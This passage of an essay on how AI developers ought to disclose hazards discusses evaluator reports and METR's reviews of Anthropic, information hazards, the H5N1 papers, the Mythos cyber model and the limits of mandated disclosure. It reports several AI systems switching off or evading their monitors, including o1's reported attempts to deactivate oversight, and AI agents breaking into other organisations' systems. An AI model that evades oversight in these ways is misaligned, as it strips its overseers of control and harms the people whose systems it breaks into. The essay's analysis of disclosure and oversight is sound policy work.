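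Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out four options for what the public might receive afterwards. In the example case, they would differ as follows:

- **No information:** the farmer does not know that anyone has examined the model.
- **A statement that the review took place:** he knows that someone has examined it, which may reassure him even if they were alarmed.
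- **A summary report:** he learns that the model sometimes interfered with its monitor, and whether the evaluator thinks it safe to release.
- **A detailed report:** he, or a newspaper he reads, can find the count of 12, how the evaluator defined an incident, the main uncertainties and any advice the company has not followed.

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings just because they were unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if nobody else dealt with them. This way, a concern too dangerous to publish could still reach someone able to act on it.

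A company can also learn more about its own incidents by preparing evidence for an evaluator. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while preparing material for METR, the company noticed a set of transcripts it had missed and found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic told the affected parties, who could secure their systems, and published an account for everyone else.

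### Whether METR can stand in for the public

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

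Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of knowing it. METR corrected this without publishing the examples, which is strong evidence that an intermediary can help the public. But readers still could not tell how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the same examples. They also depended on Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

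The terms then improved. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team and would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and it did so extensively in METR's next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

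METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what kind of information was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert's reading would be most useful.

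In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

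Redaction sometimes leaves a smaller gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents they used internally. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the information the companies redacted was important to METR's conclusions. An intermediary is a much better substitute for the public under those conditions, because readers can examine most of the evidence behind its judgement.

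*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR's later criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but they do not answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic decided how much access to give and what to redact.

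METR can therefore check a company's claims for the public, but citizens have not chosen it to decide for them and cannot dismiss it. A legislature could partly change this by appointing evaluators itself, giving them access that a company cannot withdraw, and requiring them to publish detailed reports. If the farmer thought those evaluators had been too lenient, he could vote for someone who would replace them.

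## When disclosing would itself cause harm

Suppose a lock company discovers that a simple trick opens its most popular front-door lock in seconds. Its customers would want to know so they could fit a bolt, but burglars would hear about it too. Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition also covers news that causes panic, but the lock company is worried about enabling burglars.

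Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. A description of a trick for opening a lock would be a data hazard, and news only that the lock has a weakness would be an idea hazard. The news helps a burglar, who might otherwise waste weeks on a lock with no weakness, or never try. Similarly, the first nuclear bomb showed other countries that their own attempts could succeed.

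Repeating public information can also help an attacker. There are many ways to do harm, and when experts discuss the worst ones, he no longer has to search for them. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. But secrecy can backfire, because an attacker who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom considers rather dull, and it became a bestseller.

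If a developer announces that an unusual training method worked, its rivals learn that the idea is worth pursuing before they see any details. Bostrom calls this a competitiveness hazard, but here it harms the company rather than the public. He lists ways information can do harm without weighing them against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not by itself show that anyone should keep it secret.

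### Existence, severity and method

The lock company could disclose that the danger exists (burglars can open the lock without a key), how serious it is (they need only a few seconds and no skill), and how to bring it about (the trick for opening the lock).

Most grounds for disclosure require a company to reveal that a danger exists and how severe it is, but seldom how to cause the harm. Respect for the householders means letting them decide whether to buy a bolt, which they can do without knowing how the trick works. Similarly, a patient consenting to an anaesthetic needs to know the risk of death, but not the lethal dose. The duties to rescue and not to harm require the company to reveal the method only to people who can use it to remove the danger, such as the engineers who will redesign the lock. The case for letting experts check a company's evidence comes closest to requiring wider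 disclosure of the method, since nobody can confirm that the trick takes seconds without trying it. But the company can show the trick to a few competent testers without publishing it.

A rough calculation shows why the method is different. Suppose burglars who already know the trick commit 50 burglaries a year. If the company announces the weakness but not the trick, twice as many burglars work it out, but three-quarters of households fit a bolt. If the number of burglaries is proportional both to the number of burglars who know the trick and to the number of unprotected homes, the new total is:

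50 × 2 × 1/4 = 25

If the company also publishes the trick, and twenty times as many burglars learn it, the total is:

50 × 20 × 1/4 = 250

In general, if disclosure multiplies the number of capable attackers by k, and a share p of the people at risk protect themselves, it reduces harm only when k(1 − p) is less than 1. The farmer has no way to protect himself, so p is close to 0 for people in his position. Telling the public about an AI hazard therefore makes him safer only if it hardly helps attackers or if it leads someone else, such as a regulator, to protect him. He may still have a claim to know so that he can plan his life, but that claim is weaker if the announcement would put him in more danger.

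It is sometimes hard to reveal how severe a danger is without revealing part of the method. If the company says that the trick takes seconds, burglars learn that it is simple. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a 2005 study of how many people a terrorist could kill by poisoning milk at a single dairy plant. The researchers wanted to help protect the US milk supply, but the Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish the study. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open research ultimately makes people safer.

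### The bird flu papers

A dispute over two influenza papers tested whether scientists could report a danger without publishing the method for creating it. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though the true rate may be lower because some infected people never see a doctor. It rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the US, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

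The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) contains the official statements. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would look for a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need, such as scientists watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. According to Holtcamp, *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them.

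The conclusions were themselves important news, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals in this way. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. Its members explained that society could now prepare in case nature produced such a virus, and most of this preparation did not require everyone to have the methods.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people, including some from countries where the virus was circulating, to read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable". The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, and nobody had a practical way to share the details with laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential.

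At the end of March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data and methods after some clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Most members thought the viruses described were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. They also thought the data could improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit much from it.

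The board had no legal power over the journals, as Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), but the US government accepted its new advice in April. The Dutch government still wanted Fouchier to apply for an export permit. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The board was judging revised papers with new information, so its reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason for the reversal: there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The majority and the dissenters agreed that scientists urgently needed a way to do this. A frontier developer has an easier problem, since it can start by telling one evaluator and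 one regulator.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic was in a position similar to the lock company's. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

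Anthropic let everyone learn that the danger existed and roughly how serious it was, but restricted both the details of the flaws and Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could find more of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would be irresponsible. Anthropic was reporting flaws privately to the people who could repair them. As evidence of severity, the paper reports that experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

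They admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify. To make Anthropic accountable, they published cryptographic hashes of documents about some of the flaws. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code, but changing a single letter of the document would produce a different code. When Anthropic publishes the document, which it promised to do within 135 days of reporting the flaw, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic already had the document when it published the hash, but until the document comes out, readers cannot judge whether the flaw is serious.

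The UK government's AI Security Institute was one of a few outsiders able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the institute's tests and calls the model a step up from earlier ones. This partly answers a critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, who suspected hype and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

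In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

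The review supports Anthropic's warning that the danger was real, but it also shows that a general claim about severity can cover two abilities for which the evidence is very different. Epoch AI could separate the two without the details of any unrepaired flaw.

### Delay, redaction and trusted recipients

The risk of misuse did not cancel the duty to disclose in either case. The public seldom has a claim to the method, so withholding it from them is not usually an exception to the duty. For people who do need the method, the risk changes how and when they should get it.

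Delaying disclosure works when someone can remove the danger in the meantime. Once users have installed a fix, a description of the old flaw does little harm. But a method for making a virus more contagious would be just as dangerous after 135 days, so redacting it or sharing it only with a trusted recipient works better.

Disclosing only to trusted recipients leaves other people out. Suppose a hospital depends on old software that none of Anthropic's partners maintains. In April its staff could read that AI was now very good at exploiting flaws, but they could not use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in that software. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, as it reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and in October it created three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply. A company that gives information or access to a few defenders first should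 include more of them as soon as it safely can, because the hospital's patients have as strong a claim to protection as Microsoft's customers.

### The pretext problem

A company that would lose customers by revealing a hazard often decides for itself whether revealing it is too dangerous. A lock company that does not want to replace 100,000 locks can truthfully say that announcing the flaw would help burglars. This pretext problem can arise without anyone lying, because people can sincerely overestimate a danger when it suits them.

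An interest in publishing can distort judgement too. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters in the bird flu case, accused officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both experiments, of choosing a biased agenda and speakers to make the board reverse itself. The NIH replied that it had aimed for the most rigorous scientific review. *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) covers the exchange in CIDRAP News, which is published by a centre that Osterholm directed. Anthropic may also have had something to gain from announcing that its model was dangerously capable.

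One way to detect a pretext is to ask whether the company would publish the same kind of information if the result were good news. If it publishes full transcripts of the tests its model passed but withholds the failures as too dangerous, we should be suspicious, because either kind of transcript could show attackers how the monitor works. It is harder to classify Anthropic's decision to redact METR's October assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic was protecting its business, but it may also have been protecting the public if faster progress is dangerous.

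*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* leaves companies less room to use harm as a pretext for secrecy. It concludes that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated those risks. Details of a specific vulnerability need more care and should go first to the people who can fix it. Companies can also give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. These conclusions are expert judgements rather than measurements. The hardest case is a risk that no model has demonstrated before, because attackers could learn the most from its disclosure.

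A company that wants to keep a hazard's existence or severity secret should therefore have to convince someone else, such as outside reviewers who read the unredacted version and publish their decision, their reasons and any dissent, as the NSABB did. The reviewers should be independent of the company and of anyone who gains from publication. They would also need security expertise, which scientists often lack, and they might sometimes tell a company to withhold more. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

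Each redaction should also expire on a set date unless the reviewers renew it. Otherwise, a company could keep a secret indefinitely by doing nothing. The reviewers could renew a redaction for as long as the information remained dangerous. They would often have to rely on judgement, but unlike the developer in the example case, they would not lose $50 million in contracts by deciding to publish.

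### What the developer can withhold

The idea that models can get around monitors is already public. The California report quotes OpenAI's finding that its model o1 tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism 5% of the time in tests that led it to expect a shutdown. Publishing the count of 12 incidents in 1,000 would tell attackers very little more, and neither the count nor the staff's range of estimates explains how the model got around its monitor. The risk of misuse, which the developer might cite, is therefore no reason to withhold either. If the bookkeeper asks how the model switched off its monitor, the developer may decline to answer, explaining why.

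The company has a better reason to withhold the full transcripts, which might help someone defeat a monitor. A later model might also learn from them if they ended up in its training data. The evaluator and the regulator should still get complete copies, and any other company using the same monitoring software should get the details needed to fix it.

The developer could then publish the transcripts with the dangerous steps removed. The evaluator should check that the removed passages describe those steps. If the developer replaces the monitor within 90 days, it should publish those passages too, unless the evaluator finds that this would endanger other monitors still in use.

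Deciding what to publish would be harder if the developer had instead found that its model could help with a kind of attack nobody had thought of. Naming the attack could give attackers the idea. The developer could still announce that it had found a serious danger of misuse, estimate the possible harm, name the regulator that had the details, and say when it would publish more itself. The farmer would not know what the attack was, but he could ask his representative whether the regulator was doing anything about it.

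## Whether required disclosure fulfils the duty

Suppose a law requires the developer to publish the 12 incidents, and the developer publishes them on page 212 of a 300-page report, the evening before a public holiday. It has complied with the law, but the bookkeeper still gives the earlier model access to her clients' accounts, and the farmer signs the loan for his barn without knowing there was anything to consider.

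A company complies with a rule by doing what its wording requires, but it fulfils the moral duty behind the rule by doing what the ground of that duty requires, such as giving people the information they need to decide or getting them out of danger. A company can therefore follow a disclosure law and leave people as ignorant as before, or it can tell them about a hazard that no law covers. Some gap between the law and the duty is inevitable because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. But if people rarely benefit from required disclosures, a developer can't assume that it has done its duty by filing a report.

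### More notices than anyone can read

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that people hardly ever benefit from mandated disclosure, by which they mean a law that makes one party give another a standard set of information to help the other decide something. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois. After reviewing studies from many fields, they concluded that these laws regularly fail to inform people or improve their decisions.

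One reason is that the information is too hard to understand. An Illinois law on loans includes a 71-word sentence about how lenders calculate the interest a borrower saves by repaying early. Many borrowers lack the reading or math skills to follow much simpler statements. Some readers of the developer's statement would likewise not know whether 0.1% is more or less than 12 in 1,000.

Another reason is that notices accumulate. Suppose the bookkeeper uses 30 online services, and each sends her a 4,000-word notice twice a year. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take her 16 hours a year. Even if each notice is reasonable by itself, she would be sensible to ignore most of them.

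Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think a disclosure law needs an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" to succeed. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts. The company has to interpret the rule, collect the data and write clearly. The reader then has to notice, understand and use the information. If each of these seven steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time.

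Ben-Shahar's later summary, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argues that mandated disclosure "cannot be fixed" and sometimes makes things worse. This can happen when lawmakers adopt it instead of a better rule. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two scholars overreach and ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work. The two scholars' conclusion is also limited to standard notices for people facing unfamiliar decisions, so their evidence applies much more to the plain statement for the farmer than to the transcripts for the evaluator.

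### Publishing and communicating

The philosopher Onora O'Neill developed a more basic objection in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. A person can publish something without any audience in mind, but communicating means trying to reach particular people in a way they can follow and assess. If a station announcer reads out a platform change in a language the passengers don't know, they can all hear it, but she has not told them where their train is.

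O'Neill also points out that openness reduces secrecy but does not necessarily reduce deception. People who know the public will read their words may write more evasively. If a developer's lawyers changed "lied to its testers" to "gave inconsistent status reports", the company would still publish the result but would communicate much less of it.

O'Neill's standard is about what the speaker does, so a developer doesn't have to make anyone pay attention. It can meet the standard even if the farmer never reads the statement, provided that it wrote the statement so that he could follow it, put it where people like him might see it, and gave readers some way to check it. It could also test a draft on 100 people who don't work in AI. If 60 of them thought the model had passed its tests, the statement would not be ready, however accurate it was.

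Some evidence from clinics suggests that a form can easily replace communication. In a 1983 article, Alan Meisel and Loren Roth concluded that informed consent as courts imagine it was "relatively rare" in the clinics they had examined. Patients received information and signed forms, but doctors seldom explained the options thoroughly and then asked which one the patient wanted. Doctors often gave information to get patients to cooperate with a decision the doctors had already made. Morris quotes these findings in *Dissing Disclosure* and argues that little had changed by 2002, although every US state legally required informed consent by then.

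Meisel and Roth were describing particular clinics four decades ago, so we can't infer how common the problem is today. Morris adds a study of patients with terminal cancer whose doctors had referred them to hospice care. The doctors would give 37% of these patients a frank estimate of survival, 23% no estimate, and 40% an estimate the doctors didn't believe. The median estimate given to patients was 90 days, and the median of the doctors' private estimates was 75 days, but the median patient lived for 26. Even complete honesty would have left these patients far too hopeful. Similarly, a developer that honestly reports its staff's estimates may be passing on their mistakes.

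### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A trustee should disclose what it stands to gain, so that others can allow for possible bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make the bias worse. They had 147 Carnegie Mellon University students act as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and gave each estimator a written suggestion.

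Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one version of the experiment, the estimator read in large type that the adviser was paid for high guesses. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Compared with the true average | Compared with the adviser's own best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
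| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $1.68 lower | Within $1 |
| High guesses, hidden | $20.16 | $2.00 higher | $3.32 higher |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.00 higher | Over $7 higher |

Disclosure therefore raised the average suggestion by $4. An estimator who read the warning would have had to subtract $4 just to be as close to the truth as one who knew nothing about the conflict and took their adviser's suggestion at face value. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, or because they feel a warning makes exaggeration fair.

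People also find it hard to discount a number they have already seen. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes another experiment, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

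It is less certain that disclosure harms people receiving advice than that it leads advisers to exaggerate. Sah (2019) repeated an experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and, like the original study, found little or no sign that disclosure made estimates higher or less accurate. Professionals may also behave better than students playing for a few dollars, because they have reputations to lose. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or norms reduce the perverse effects. But they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

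Studies of disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors also have mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins fell after Massachusetts passed a disclosure law. Prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as branded ones, so some patients may have gone without drugs they needed. A 2012 federal disclosure law hardly changed the average payment, and the money became concentrated among fewer doctors.

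These findings apply more to the developer's estimates than to its count of 12. If the developer announces that it will profit from the release and then puts the risk at 0.1%, readers may not correct the figure enough, and its staff may feel freer to favour a low one. The count is harder to distort because others can check it against the transcripts.

### A letter in the window

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Restaurants got an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for a score in the 80s and a C for one in the 70s. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the change, using differences in when cities in the county made the cards compulsory. Inspection scores rose. Customers also became more sensitive to hygiene. Revenue rose by about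 6% at A-grade restaurants and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones.

Inspectors may have become reluctant to give a restaurant 89 points, which would raise scores even if kitchens were no cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning and estimated that the cards reduced them by about 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that an earlier salmonella outbreak in southern California could explain this fall. It is therefore doubtful that the cards made people healthier, but there is still good evidence that customers noticed them.

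Customers had good reason to notice the card. It shows a single letter on a scale that every restaurant shares, an outsider assigns the grade, and customers see it at the door, when they can still eat somewhere else. The owner can also respond by cleaning the kitchen, which benefits even the customers who never look at the card.

A disclosure to the bookkeeper could have most of these features. Suppose an independent tester gives every leading model the same 1,000 tasks, and the sign-up page shows that this model interfered with its monitor in 12 of them and a rival model did so in 2. She could understand this in a few seconds and choose the rival. The comparison would be less reliable than a kitchen inspection, because a model may recognise the test and a company may train its model to pass it. The tester would have to keep changing the tasks.

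Letter grades work much less well for catastrophic risk. A "B" would hide the disagreement between estimates of 0.1% and 2%, and the farmer can't avoid the risk by taking his business elsewhere. Grades can also mislead when they only rank companies against each other, because the top company may still be dangerous. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes an index for which seven independent experts graded nine AI companies. Anthropic came first, although the same experts criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

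### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and by the summer a hazard had already fallen outside its wording. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, partly fulfilling its moral duty in a way that SB 53 did not require.

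In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The example case would still fall outside this definition, because the model switched off its own developer's monitor.

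OpenAI and a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, also disagree about whether the company has complied with SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that no tiers appeared with OpenAI's next three releases. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It did publish assessments under a separate framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

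If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the law, but if OpenAI is right, a company can comply without publishing the ratings its own framework describes. Outsiders lack those ratings either way. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The developer in the example case expects to lose $50 million in contracts by publishing, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine.

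The advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions, because the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance. The Midas Project's complaint, which reached the public through a magazine, fits this prediction.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and colleagues judge SB 53 by a different aim, which is to produce evidence for future policy. They describe the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify what the companies say. They call it a "critical first step", but after a year they think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI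 that fully automates AI research. The state would need the first two to verify companies' disclosures, so for now the approach relies more on trust than the report's title suggests.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that weak rules displace better ones, and that worry may apply here too. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, told Pho that the veto was a mistake. But we do not know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, or whether Newsom would have signed it if disclosure had not been an option.

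### What transparency scores measure

The most systematic record of what AI companies publish is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the sources of its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

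The fall partly reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Two of these, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score, 14. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

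The scores date from December 2025, so we cannot use them to judge whether SB 53 has helped. They also measure how much a company publishes, not how safe its models are or whether anyone understands the information. IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are safer than Google's. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model did well because it had already seen the questions.

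### What has to happen besides publication

Consent requires a real chance to refuse. Suppose the developer moves the bookkeeper to its new model on Saturday and sends her a clear notice on Monday. By then she has borne the risk for two days. If she is also locked into an 11-month contract and no other program can open her records, she can hardly refuse even after the notice. The developer should tell her before the change and let her leave with her records and without a penalty. The developer cannot give the farmer a similar choice, so publication never secures his consent.

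A trustee has to act loyally as well as disclose its interests, and the coin jars suggest why. If staff bonuses depend on the release, the staff have the same reason to prefer low risk estimates after the company discloses this. The company would do better to pay them the same whether or not it releases the model, or to get the estimates from people with nothing to gain. Similarly, a solicitor who wants to buy the nephew's house for himself should not assume that saying so is enough.

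A rescuer's warning fulfils the duty only if it works. A lifeguard who can't be heard over the wind should blow her whistle. Similarly, a developer that emails a regulator a 200-page file should phone to check that someone has read it and knows which page matters.

People with a right to know are also entitled to corrections. If the developer finds that it overlooked 31 incidents, it should announce the new total as prominently as it announced the 12, rather than just amend a file that few people are likely to reopen.

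Self-government needs institutions that can respond, such as a legislature with time to hold hearings and a regulator with the power to delay a release. A developer can't create these by itself, and it has not failed in its duty just because legislators vote to do nothing. But it can publish early enough for these institutions to act, answer their questions, and avoid weakening them. A company that published the 12 incidents while lobbying to abolish the regulator's power to delay releases would be giving citizens information and making it useless to them. Where no institution can respond, a developer cannot claim that the public has accepted the risk, even if it has disclosed everything it should.

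### Readers who act for everyone else

A defender of required disclosure can reply that a 300-page report may be useful even if hardly anyone reads it, as long as the right people do. Few people check a company's accounts, but investors and journalists do, and their findings reach everyone else. The Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers by comparing OpenAI's framework with its later publications, a comparison that very few of OpenAI's customers would have made.

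This is a good reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but it depends on what information the experts have. OpenAI had published its framework, so The Midas Project could see that a rating was missing. It could not tell from the framework what the rating should have been, so it would need the test results to catch a false rating.

Whether disclosure fulfils the duty also depends on who the experts are. Doctors interpret medical evidence for their patients, and Meisel and Roth saw them use information to get patients to agree. Experts are more trustworthy if they gain nothing from a particular answer, and if several of them read the same evidence. Few people can judge AI risk reports, and companies want to hire those who can. One person who helped write the Carnegie report now works at Anthropic, one who advised on it works at OpenAI, and another who helped write it has joined the California office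 that receives incident reports. These moves do not show that anyone was biased, and the last may help the office understand those reports. But they are a reason to fund some experts publicly, so that they can afford to stay outside the industry.

The developer is still responsible for whether the news reaches the farmer, even if it relies on experts to explain it. If it publishes the count of 12 with the evidence behind it, and a newspaper explains the result clearly enough for him to follow, the developer has reached him with someone else's help. But if a month passes and nobody outside the industry has mentioned the incidents, the developer knows that he probably has not heard. It should then send the plain statement to newspapers, farmers' unions and his representatives, and offer to answer their questions.
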